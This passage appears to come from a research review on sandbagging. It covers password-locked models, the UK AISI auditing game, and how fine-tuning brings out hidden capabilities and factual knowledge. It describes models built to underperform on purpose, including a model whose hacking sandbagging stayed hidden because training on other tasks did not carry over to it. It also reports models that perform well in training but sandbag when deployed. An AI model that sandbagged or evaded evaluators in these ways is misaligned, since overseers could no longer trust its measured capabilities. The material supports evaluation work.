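Seven billion weights was small even in 2024, but so far there is little sign that ordinary locks are harder to undo in larger models. The eleven password-locked models in the grafting experiments ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of their hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, including 100% for the largest. (A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model scored higher than it had with the password.) Taylor and colleagues needed only one demonstration per task for 70-billion-weight models to match or exceed their scores with the password.

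Niyigaba and colleagues went down to four demonstrations on multiple-choice tests, with models of 20 to 70 billion weights. They had not locked these models. They put an instruction to underperform in the prompt and left the weights as they were. These are the results on WMDP:

| Model | Told to underperform | With five solved examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning on four demonstrations | Standard deviation over five runs |
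|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49% | 48% | 57% | 2 points |
| Mistral-24B | 25% | 20% | 59% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 64% | 55% | 15 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15% | 22% | 58% | 13 points |

(For the Llama model, fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, not the full network.) On average, four demonstrations did far better here than the MMLU curve would suggest. The likely reason is that the model only has to learn to disregard an instruction, whereas thousands of examples had built the other lock into its weights. But single runs can differ widely from the average. With Qwen3-32B, one run could easily have produced 40% and another 69%. The spread narrowed with 8 and then 16 demonstrations, which is a good reason to use more examples even when a few are enough on average.

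The most extreme result comes from *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). A model organism is a model that researchers build with a particular flaw so that they can study it. Finke and colleagues rebuilt the earlier kinds of model organism that withhold answers and trained each on a weaker model's outputs. After one or two training steps of two examples each, every model gave at least some of the answers it had been withholding. They then built a more resistant model, which still withheld its answers after that much training but began to give them soon afterwards.

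### What a small number of examples indicates

A large gain from a handful of examples is evidence that the model already had the knowledge. This evidence is very strong for programming. The test contained about 770 problems, and one solved problem cannot include the solutions to 770 others, though it can change which of its abilities the model uses.

Some of the training that brought out hidden knowledge could not have taught the answers. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a few of the weak model's own bad answers, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Finke and colleagues found that training on unrelated conversations often made their earlier models stop withholding knowledge. In both cases, the training seems to have damaged the lock and exposed knowledge the models already had.

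With an ordinary model the inference is weaker, because a few examples may have taught it only the format or a useful method. Taylor and colleagues saw single demonstrations improve some of their unlocked models too. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly point out that when a little fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it isn't always clear whether the fine-tuning brings out abilities the safety training had hidden or restores abilities it had removed. They could be sure in their own experiments because they had hidden the abilities themselves.

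Needing many examples also does not show that a model was learning new facts. The locked MMLU model could already answer the questions when given the password, but it took a few hundred demonstrations to bring out most of that performance without it. A tester who attributed any gain after, say, 50 examples to teaching would have misclassified most of this recovery.

A tester can compare the size of the gain with what the examples could have taught the model. The final MMLU test had about 3,090 questions, so a rise of 30 points would mean over 900 more correct answers. For 300 demonstrations to account for that gain, each would have to help with about three other questions on average. That is possible if the questions overlap, but much less plausible if they concern independent facts.

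### Whether natural hidden knowledge would come out as easily

A password lock may be a harder or easier case than those testers meet in practice. The post *three types of model organism* lists password-locked models among "worst-case" model organisms, which researchers make as difficult as possible so that they can stress-test a technique. If the lock is harder than the natural problem, a method that opens it should also work on natural cases. But the post warns that this inference needs a good reason, and that no model organism can prove that a failure is absent.

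There are several reasons to doubt that password locks are the worst case for fine-tuning. The password is hard to guess, but other prompts opened some of these locks on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning doesn't need the password either. In one of the grafting experiments, the researchers gradually moved an internal value from its locked setting towards its honest one. Accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60% of the way there, then jumped. If the lock works this way, training only has to push one quantity past a threshold, which could explain why a few examples are enough.

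Greenblatt and colleagues also point to a difference in salience. They had trained the locked model to give excellent answers whenever the prompt contained the password, so its weights already encoded a polished way of doing the task. A natural model may have encountered the relevant facts only once or twice in pretraining, with no practice at answering exam questions about them. Its ability would be less salient, and it might need many more demonstrations. They therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about unintentional failures to show an ability.

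Taylor and colleagues expect that models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning may be harder to elicit than password-locked ones. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* suggests studying deeply ingrained behaviours instead, since model organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming is not. Finke and colleagues argue that when a lock is very easy to remove, removing it is stronger evidence that the lock was weak than that the elicitation method is effective.

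I would not go so far as to discard the counts.

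## How closely the training tasks must match the test

Most of the experiments that recovered hidden knowledge from a few examples drew their training questions from the same pool as the test. Testers can't always do this, and sometimes they choose not to, because training questions very close to the test can teach the model the answers. But if a model hides its knowledge only on the tested subject, training it on less similar questions may not stop it from doing so.

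Redwood Research points out that if a model sandbags on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to remove the habit by accident, since developers are always trying to make the model better at something. Sandbagging on only a few tasks is more likely to survive training, but it produces odd scores. Language models tend to do worse on harder problems, so a poor result on an easy task stands out. On a knowledge test, a tester could compare neighbouring subjects and look more closely at a model that scores 80% on general microbiology but 40% on equally difficult questions from a closely related field. This check doesn't help when nobody knows what score to expect, as in Redwood's example of a model's ability to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector.

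### Training on one subject and testing on others

Greenblatt and colleagues measured how far unlocking generalizes. They fine-tuned password-locked models on 512 good demonstrations from one part of the material and, for comparison, trained the same models on 512 demonstrations from the full range. They divided the mathematics problems into three broad groups by topic, and separately by difficulty. They also divided MMLU into broad groups of subjects and named the subject in each prompt so that the model could easily tell them apart. Finally, they locked one model on both programming and mathematics and trained it on only one of the two.

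In mathematics, training on one group of problems raised the average score as much as training on all of them. That isn't very surprising, since a single worked solution was often enough to unlock the rest. The other two cases are more informative because their tasks differ more, as programming does from mathematics or law from biology. In these cases too, training on one part usually recovered as much performance as training on everything, although on MMLU the result depended on which subjects the researchers trained on.

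Unlocking may have spread so easily because a model with a single password has only one behavior to unlearn. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also built models with a different password for each domain, and trained them to answer badly when the prompt contained another domain's password. Unlocking spread about as strongly as before, even after only a few demonstrations and when the researchers counted only the domains they had left out of training. One interpretation they offer is that correct answers in general remain more salient to the model than correct answers in a single domain such as biology, even when researchers try to make the narrower category stand out.

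However, these locks worked less well than the single-password ones, as the models scored higher without the password and lower with it. The problem was worst where the domains were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty in mathematics. So the experiment may show only that this way of building subject-by-subject locks doesn't work well, and a better method might produce locks that training on another subject doesn't open.

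In a further variation, the researchers left one domain out of the locking to see whether training on it would unlock the model more easily. The lock spread to the omitted domain anyway, and unlocking took about as many demonstrations as with an ordinary locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues describe training on such a domain as not very effective, but their curves suggest only that it was no easier than usual. The model was already answering badly in the omitted domain, so training still had bad answers to correct. They did not build a model that does well on the training questions and badly on the test, which is a harder case.

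### The UK auditing game

Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game at UK AISI with researchers from Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of about the same size had to identify which models underperformed and on which tests.

| Model | Built from | Underperforms on | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | Most tests | None |
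| Oak | Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | Hacking challenges only | Overuses double negatives, repeats the answer options |
| Baobab | Devstral Small | Nothing | The same habits as Oak |
| Maple | Mistral Large | Nothing | Sometimes switches language while reasoning |
| Yew | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Nothing | Extra layers that do nothing, so that it looks larger |

The red team added the odd habits to mislead the blue team, and also chose the five tests. BIG-Bench Hard contains mixed reasoning problems, BigCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions. In Intercode CTF, the model uses software tools to find a hidden string of text in each of 78 computer-security challenges. The fifth test was tic-tac-toe. A model counted as underperforming if its password raised its score by at least 10 points on at least one test. To win, the blue team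 had to rate each underperformer at least 90% likely to be underperforming, rate each harmless model no more than 50% likely, and support its accusations with evidence that the referee found clear.

The red team trained Cedar and Oak differently. It trained Cedar to match the word-by-word probabilities of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, mostly on educational web pages, with some chat and school mathematics. None of that text came from the game's tests, but Cedar's underperformance still spread to them. The red team trained Oak on invented hacking tasks. Oak learned to imitate poor work when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and good work when it was indented by two. Its training data also included about a thousand correct answers to ordinary questions, some from MMLU and WMDP, to preserve its ability on everything else.

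In the first phase, when the blue team could not train the models, it put the probability of underperformance above 90% for all three harmless models and wrongly declared Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". It was right only about Oak. In an earlier, easier trial round, the blue team caught a model that underperformed only on programming, mainly because it made obviously deliberate mistakes, such as dropping the last row of a table. The model's scores were also suspicious because it beat a small reference model by about 30 points at hacking but did no better than that model at programming, which is the kind of unevenness Redwood Research describes.

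### One demonstration of the tested task

In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could train on up to sixteen demonstrations per test, written by a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus. It used only one because it expected that more would also raise the scores of harmless models, making the underperformers harder to identify. For each model and test, the team looked for a question that Claude consistently answered correctly and the model consistently got wrong. It then trained the model on Claude's solution up to 64 times, saved copies along the way, and kept the copy that scored best on the test.

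This brought out everything the passwords brought out, and more. The last column below gives the score of the original 70-billion-parameter Llama after the same training on a single demonstration.

| Model and test | Default | With password | After one demonstration | Original Llama after one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, mixed reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Cedar, programming | 44% | 48% | 53% | 50% |
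| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% | 55% |
| Cedar, hacking | 31% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking | 28% | 41% | 64% | 63% |

The last two columns never differ by more than four points. After training on one demonstration, the models the red team had altered performed about as well as the unaltered model would after the same training.

That comparison helps to explain why one demonstration raised Oak's score by 36 points when the password raised it by only 13, a gap that Taylor and colleagues warn could mislead a tester about how much Oak was holding back. The original Llama, from which Oak was made, scored 57% on the hacking test before any fine-tuning. The password left Oak 16 points below that score. The demonstration took Oak 7 points above it, close to the 6 points that the original also gained. The 16 points may be ability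 that the password failed to bring out, or ability that the red team's training had damaged so lightly that one demonstration could repair it. Very little of the gain can be new knowledge, because the solution to one challenge does not contain the solutions to the 28 or so others that Oak went on to solve.

Taylor and colleagues obtained Oak's hacking score only after the game. During the game, the blue team ran out of time before it could set up training on tasks that involve tools.

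### Cedar improved across tasks and Oak did not

The blue team had no hacking demonstrations, so it trained models on one test and scored them on another. This worked well with Cedar. Training it on one solved science question raised its hacking score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41 points, to 100%. Later analysis found strong gains from training on any of the tests except tic-tac-toe, which did little to improve scores on the other four.

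Even in this favourable case, the 17-point gain took Cedar only to about 48% on the hacking test, compared with 58% with the password and 59% after training on hacking itself. A tester who had trained Cedar only on science questions would have seen a large improvement, concluded that the underperformance was gone, and reported a figure about 10 points too low.

The blue team trained Oak on mixed reasoning and on programming, but its hacking score did not change. A more thorough search after the game found almost no transfer from any test. A demonstration from the reasoning test raised Oak's score on similar reasoning problems by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. One would expect this if the model was already doing its best on the training task.

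The result misled the blue team. In the first phase, the team had put the probability that Oak was underperforming at 93%. After seeing no transfer, it lowered that to 49% and classified the model as harmless, reversing the only verdict it had got right. It correctly identified Cedar as underperforming, with a probability of 96%, and Maple as harmless, so it finished with two correct verdicts out of five. If a score doesn't rise after training on other tasks, the tester learns very little about a model that might underperform selectively.

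The blue team tried to train away refusals with about 4,000 examples, but this lowered most scores, and later runs with different settings did not help either. Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter and colleagues, had used this kind of training to recover hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the earlier work succeeded because its examples were often much closer to the tests. Showing the model good answers to similar questions may have mattered more than teaching it to be helpful.

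In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary, two of the researchers, Taylor and Bloom, call the failure against selective underperformance disappointing because good demonstrations of the tested task will be hard to get for many of the abilities that matter most. They list as an open problem how to train a model on tasks where it isn't sandbagging so that it stops sandbagging on others.

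The game can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because it had one blue team and both underperformers in the final came from the same Llama model.

### Gains in models with nothing to hide

Models that were not sandbagging also improved. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions from 55% to 65%, and the blue team continued to believe that it was sandbagging there. The small Llama that the team used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on mixed reasoning. It gained just as much on that test from a programming demonstration, so improvement across tasks did not prove sandbagging either. In tic-tac-toe, where a model could win by copying the demonstrated moves, Baobab rose from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%.

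Part of these gains comes from how the blue team measured them. It compared the untrained model with whichever of several trained copies scored best on the test itself. Random variation alone makes the best of several copies look somewhat better than it is. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

With hindsight, a cut-off would have worked on four of the five tests, all except tic-tac-toe. On those four, no harmless model gained more than 10 points, while Cedar and Oak gained at least 17 wherever their scores with and without the password differed by at least 10 points. But the blue team could not have known where to set the cut-off, because it could calibrate only on a few models it knew to be harmless, and different models respond differently to the same training. No cut-off would have worked on tic-tac-toe, where the harmless Baobab gained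 70 points and Cedar only 41.

To remove underperformance, a tester can train every model on the tested task and use the higher scores, whatever caused the lower ones, so no cut-off is needed. If a harmless model also improves, the tester has either found ability that simple prompting missed or set the bound a little too high. Neither is a serious mistake when estimating how capable the model might be. A detector, however, must classify both underperforming and harmless models correctly, because accusing a harmless model is also an error.

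The two kinds of model are also less distinct than their labels in the game. Taylor and Bloom argue that a password-locked model has the same structure as an ordinary model that testers have prompted badly, since both would do better in some other circumstance. They think the red team should have either trained the harmless models to their full ability before the game or built underperformers that in some sense represented themselves as underperforming.

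Detecting sandbagging is still useful. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that a model found to be sandbagging might be deceptive in other ways, which a corrected score would not reveal. It also notes that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model. For testers without that access, removing sandbagging isn't easier than detecting it.

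### Choosing questions for a knowledge test

The dilemma is milder for knowledge than for skills, because two questions can match in everything that might trigger underperformance and still concern different facts. In a geography test, for example, "Which sea does the Danube flow into?" and "Which of these rivers flows into the Black Sea?" concern the same fact, so training on one teaches the answer to the other. "Which sea does the Rhine flow into?" has the same subject, format and difficulty as the first question, but knowing the answer for the Danube doesn't help with it. A tester can therefore train on the Danube question and test on the Rhine question without giving up either kind of protection.

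The training questions should match the test questions in subject, format, difficulty and apparent danger, and differ only in the facts they ask about. The simplest way to do this is to start with one pool of questions, group those that depend on the same fact, and assign each whole group to training or testing. This works best when the facts are independent. When facts are related, such as several properties that follow from one principle, the tester has to put all the questions about them in one larger group.

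It also helps to draw training questions from every topic. Suppose a test has ten topics with 40 questions each, and the tester draws 30 training questions at random from the 400. The chance that at least one topic goes unrepresented is about one in three. If the model withholds answers on that topic alone, it could behave like Oak, and the final score would be too low. Drawing three questions from each topic prevents this without adding any training questions. The draw could still miss a habit of withholding answers on part of a topic, but such a habit would affect fewer questions.

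Harmless training questions can supplement ones that match the hazardous test, for instance to teach the format, but should not replace them. Harmless questions are plentiful, and training only on them would avoid the need to collect a second set of sensitive answers. Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that this would often work, since unlocking usually spread between MMLU subjects, and Cedar suggests the same. Oak shows how it can fail. The red team had kept Oak's ability on ordinary exam questions by training it on correct answers to them, and had confined the poor work to hacking. A model with the same kind of division between general science and hazardous biology could be trained on any amount of general science and still withhold the hazardous answers.

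Matching the subject may not be enough if a model can recognise training by some other sign. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to remove the habit with further training. Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning worked, but according to a summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, models that could tell training from deployment performed well in training and went on sandbagging afterwards. This is a reason to train with the same instructions, layout and answer format as the knowledge test, down to details as small as the indentation that controlled Oak.

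### What carries over to factual recall

None of the five tests in the UK game measured plain recall. The science questions came closest, but the models reasoned at length before choosing an answer, and the demonstration was a full worked solution. Testers should therefore not expect one example to be enough when the answer is a single letter, and the few hundred examples that MMLU required are a better guide to how many they will need.

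On the science questions, fine-tuning on one solved problem raised the scores of the three harmless models and the two unaltered Llamas by 5 to 10 points. One problem can't have taught them the facts behind the other questions. Apart from whatever choosing the best copy added, the gain must have come from learning something general, such as a better way of working through the options. A tester who sees a rise of that size on a knowledge test should therefore not conclude that the model was concealing anything or that fine-tuning taught it new facts.

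Transfer between subjects is the least certain part. In all these experiments, researchers hid an ability behind a condition, and training that weakened the condition made the hidden answers available together. Facts that a model fails to recall for ordinary reasons may have no such condition in common. Training on the same subject as the test would then guarantee much less, because practice at recalling one obscure fact may not make another easier to recall.

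## What fine-tuning does with facts a model has and has not stored

Training a model to recall one fact can help it recall another only if it already knows the second to some degree. Several groups have measured how well it must know the second fact, using harmless questions about people, places and companies. They didn't hide any facts in the models beforehand, so their results concern facts that were in a model's pretraining data but that it can't reliably produce.

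### Four degrees of knowing a fact

Many of these studies sort facts on a scale that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They ask the model the same question many times and count the correct answers. For each question they write ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen solved examples of the same kind of question before the question itself. For each prompt they collect one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it draws each token partly at random.

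| Category | Rule | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes |
| Partly known ("MaybeKnown" in the paper) | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist |
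| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County |

The ten prompts matter because the model's answer changes with the examples in the prompt. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer prompts, the "unknown" category included more facts that the model could answer after fine-tuning.

The borders between the categories are still rough. If a model answers "journalist" 1% of the time when asked for someone's occupation, the chance that the word appears at least once in 160 independent samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80%, so some facts classed as weakly known are lucky guesses. Strict grading causes errors in the other direction. Gekhman and colleagues found that, of 100 answers the grading program had marked wrong, 10 either paraphrased the official answer or differed from it in how specific they were.

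### New facts go in slowly and do damage

Gekhman and colleagues applied the scale to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. Every training set had 6,142 questions of twelve kinds, such as where a person was born or who someone married, and the researchers varied the share of unknown facts. No person, place or other thing in the test questions or answers appeared in the fine-tuning questions or answers, so the model had to use what it had learned in pretraining, or guess, to get a test question right. Training continued for 50 passes, by which point the model answered every training question correctly.

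The model learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had most of the known training answers right but only a few of the unknown ones. As it memorized the rest, accuracy outside the training set fell. Leaving the unknown facts out of training made almost no difference at the peak but a large one after 50 passes, and that difference grew with the share of unknown facts.

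The researchers summarized this in a linear formula. If K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts, then test accuracy in percent is roughly

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Learning a training set of entirely known facts raises accuracy by about 7 percentage points, and learning one of entirely unknown facts lowers it by about 8. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. For a training set that is half unknown, it predicts that memorizing the unknown half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. Accuracy did fall by about that much, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end, although the formula puts both scores more than 2 points too low. On seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs, so learning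 the locations of unfamiliar towns made the model slightly worse at naming the founders of companies.

Because fine-tuning teaches new facts slowly, a few passes over the training questions will add few of them, which helps keep the upper bound tight. The damage from fine-tuning lowers the fine-tuned score, which may then understate the model's knowledge. A tester can avoid most of this damage by scoring the model on a separate set of questions after each pass and stopping when the score peaks.

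### How deep fine-tuning reaches

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time and broke down its test accuracy by category. These are the results at the peak, in percent:

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known | Partly known | Weakly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| Partly known | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
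| Weakly known | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

Training on partly known facts gave the best overall score. The model then correctly answered 70% of the partly known test questions, 12% of the weakly known ones and 1% of the unknown ones. Before training, its greedy answers to the last two groups were all wrong by definition, so the 12% and 1% are gains from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mainly helped with facts that the model could already state with some prompts.

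Fine-tuning recovers far less here than in the password-lock experiments, where it often restored 90% or more of the hidden performance. A weakly known fact is faintly stored rather than locked away, and training on other facts does little to strengthen it.

How far the fine-tuned score falls short of stored knowledge depends on which facts count as stored. About 24% of the test facts were highly known, 26% partly known and 18% weakly known. If all three groups count, the model had stored 67% of the answers, but its best fine-tuned score was 43.6%. Counting all three overstates the gap, because the weakly known group includes lucky guesses. Excluding that group entirely lowers the stored share to 49%, which is still almost 6 points above the fine-tuned score. A fine-tuned score is therefore not a strict upper bound on what the weights contain when the model has to write the answer itself.

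Training on the natural mixture worked about as well as training on the partly known facts alone, so a tester who draws training questions at random from the pool loses little by not sorting them. Overtraining is the greater danger. After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model's accuracy on highly known facts fell from 96% to 56%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, PaLM. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two newer open models, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, only on partly known facts. Qwen2 then correctly answered 85% of highly known test questions, 57% of partly known, 18% of weakly known and 1.6% of unknown ones, much the same pattern as PaLM's.

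They also sorted some 169,000 facts again after training. With Qwen2, 10.7% of those in the two lowest categories had moved up, although the model had not trained on any of them. But about 5% moved up by chance when they sorted the facts twice without training in between, so perhaps half of the apparent gain is noise. The larger jumps are more convincing, because 3,618 facts went from the bottom two categories straight to highly known, and none did so in the retest. Training may have taught the model some of these facts, since most of the names in the facts that became partly known were also linked to names in the training set. Another 9% of the highly known facts fell to the bottom two categories, which never happened in the retest either. A second round of training, which added the newly improved facts, raised test accuracy from 33.0% to 33.8%. Further rounds brought no gain, so a tester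 can't reach the deeper facts just by repeating the procedure.

### Why obscure training facts make a model recall less

A fact can be obscure without being new to the model. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) compared training on well-known facts with training on facts that a model had probably seen only a few times. They used Llama 7B and Mistral 7B and split each set of training questions into a better-known and a lesser-known half. They report that training on the better-known half led to higher scores than training on the lesser-known half, by 7 points on MMLU, 6 points on PopQA (short questions about more and less popular subjects) and 4 points on EntityQuestions, which Gekhman and colleagues had also used.

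The MMLU experiment covered only the history questions, which are multiple-choice like those in WMDP. In the detailed results, Llama scored 61.4% after training on the better-known half, 55.6% after the lesser-known half and 58.8% after both. Every answer in training was correct, so the choice of questions alone changed the score by almost 6 points.

In their explanation, a question such as "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" has two useful parts, the name and the word "occupation". If the model remembers the person well, it can reduce its loss by relying on the name, but if the memory is faint, it does better by relying on "occupation" and giving a common answer such as "actor". Training on faintly remembered people therefore shifts the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word influences the output, away from the name. This shift affects every question about occupations,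 including those about people the model does remember.

Ghosal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a very small network with a single layer. They define the salience S of a fact as the strength of the stored link between its subject and the correct answer. The network answers wrongly once its attention to the subject falls to

d / S

or below, where d is a constant. Facts with low salience are therefore the first to disappear from the model's answers, even though the stored links have not changed.

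A controlled experiment supports this account in a real model. The researchers built two training sets, one about famous subjects and one about obscure subjects, in which the only answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They tested Llama on questions with other answers, so that repeating the training answers would not help. It scored 44.5% after training on the famous set and 37.4% after the obscure one, compared with 20.1% when prompted without fine-tuning. The version trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the names in the questions. The two versions scored about the same on the most popular fifth of the test facts, and the gap between them was among the less popular ones.

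This complicates the advice to match the training questions to the test's difficulty. If a hazardous-knowledge test asks about obscure facts, matched training questions will be obscure too, and training on them may suppress some of the knowledge the tester is looking for. But a random half of the training questions worked almost as well as the better-known half, so a tester can keep the matched questions and add easier ones from the same field. Using only the easiest questions would be a mistake, since PaLM did worse after training on highly known facts alone than after training on partly known ones.

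### When the fine-tuned score is lower than the default score

The tester assumes that fine-tuning does not make a model worse at the test. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) found a case where it did. They asked LLaMA-7B 2,000 short factual questions and graded each response first on whether it matched the official answer exactly, and then on whether it contained that answer at all.

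| Version of LLaMA-7B | Exact match | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the question only | 14.7% | 35.2% |
| Prompted with ten solved examples | 35.1% | 36.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 5,000 questions | 28.8% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 2,500 known facts | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 2,500 unknown facts | 27.6% | 28.8% |
| Fine-tuned on shuffled, mostly wrong answers | 10.8% | 12.5% |

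Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled the exact-match score of the model that saw only the question, but lowered its score under the looser scoring rule by 5 points. Before fine-tuning, the model had often known the answer but given it within a longer reply, so the apparent gain came from learning to answer briefly.

The looser rule favours a model that rambles, since a long reply has more chances to include the right words, but this can't explain the whole loss. With ten solved examples in the prompt, the untrained model answered briefly and still beat every fine-tuned version under both rules. A tester who reported only the fine-tuned score would have missed about 7 points of knowledge that a good prompt brought out. The safest estimate is the highest score from any method, including careful prompting. The last row of the table shows that errors in the training answers can do far more damage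 than obscure facts.

Training a model to follow instructions can similarly hurt its performance. With ten examples in the prompt, the pretrained version of Mistral 7B scored 40.8% by exact match and the instruction-trained version scored 27.2%. The instruction training was not meant to improve performance on this test, so the comparison is weak evidence about elicitation. But it suggests that testers should ask for the pretrained version as well as the finished product.

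Making a model more truthful can also reduce the number of facts it states. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43% to 62%, but it answered only 59% of them, so it got about 36% of the whole test right. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in longer answers. They removed from the training data any claim that their model, Qwen 3 4B, could not consistently recall before fine-tuning. When asked for 500 short biographies, the fine-tuned model made claims that were 56% correct, up from 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused 252 of the requests instead of 4, and the number of correct claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. This training makes sense for a product people rely on, but a tester trying to measure the most a model knows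 needs it to attempt every question.

### Two explanations of the damage

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the 2024 result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other highly known facts. In the smallest Qwen model, test accuracy rose to 93% within two passes over the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

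Kaplan and colleagues were also able to separate learning the format from learning facts. When they updated only the attention parts of the network, accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93%, and the model learned 1% of the new facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers, the other main part of the network, gave almost the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. In a more realistic trial with 15,000 general instructions, attention-only training raised factual accuracy from 82% to 86%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 79.5%. A tester who wants to teach the test format and very few facts could try attention-only training, although the researchers did not test whether it also removes sandbagging.

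Unlike Ghosal and colleagues, they think the damage occurs because new facts interfere with old ones stored under similar names. To test this, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After training on a million invented facts, the model's accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts and names of intermediate realism, the damage increased steadily with how closely the model's internal representations of the invented names resembled those of real cities.

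This is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning any unknown fact teaches a model to answer without relying on its knowledge. It doesn't rule that idea out, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) provides further evidence for the attention account. It reports that learning new facts reduces a model's attention to the key names in a question, and that adding a few known facts late in training restores it. The damage was worst when every fact of a given type was new to the model, even if there were few such facts.

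Both explanations suggest that narrow technical tests are a difficult case. Their questions often involve many similar names, and a weaker model may know almost nothing about some of the topics. Including known facts from each topic in the training set should help under either explanation.

### Facts that a model stores but does not state

The methods described so far judge a model's knowledge by what it writes, so a fact it never writes counts as unknown. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, examined the network's internal activity instead. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if the model had never produced it. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activity while the network processes a question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether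 the answer is correct. They trained the probe on other facts, so it could not simply have learned the answers to the test questions.

For each question, they measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scored higher. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. When asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe still ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

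For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one. Most of these facts would count as unknown on the four-category scale. So recovering only 1% of unknown facts through fine-tuning does not show that the other 99% are missing from the weights.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied much larger models whose weights they could not inspect. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed the stricter test on about a quarter to a third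 of them.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. It could directly recall 85% of the stored facts from the most popular pages, but only 63% of those from the least popular. The original passage may have helped the models guess some answers, and Wikipedia is probably better represented in their training data than specialist literature. Still, the models failed to recall many facts they had stored, even though they were not password-locked and had no incentive to underperform.

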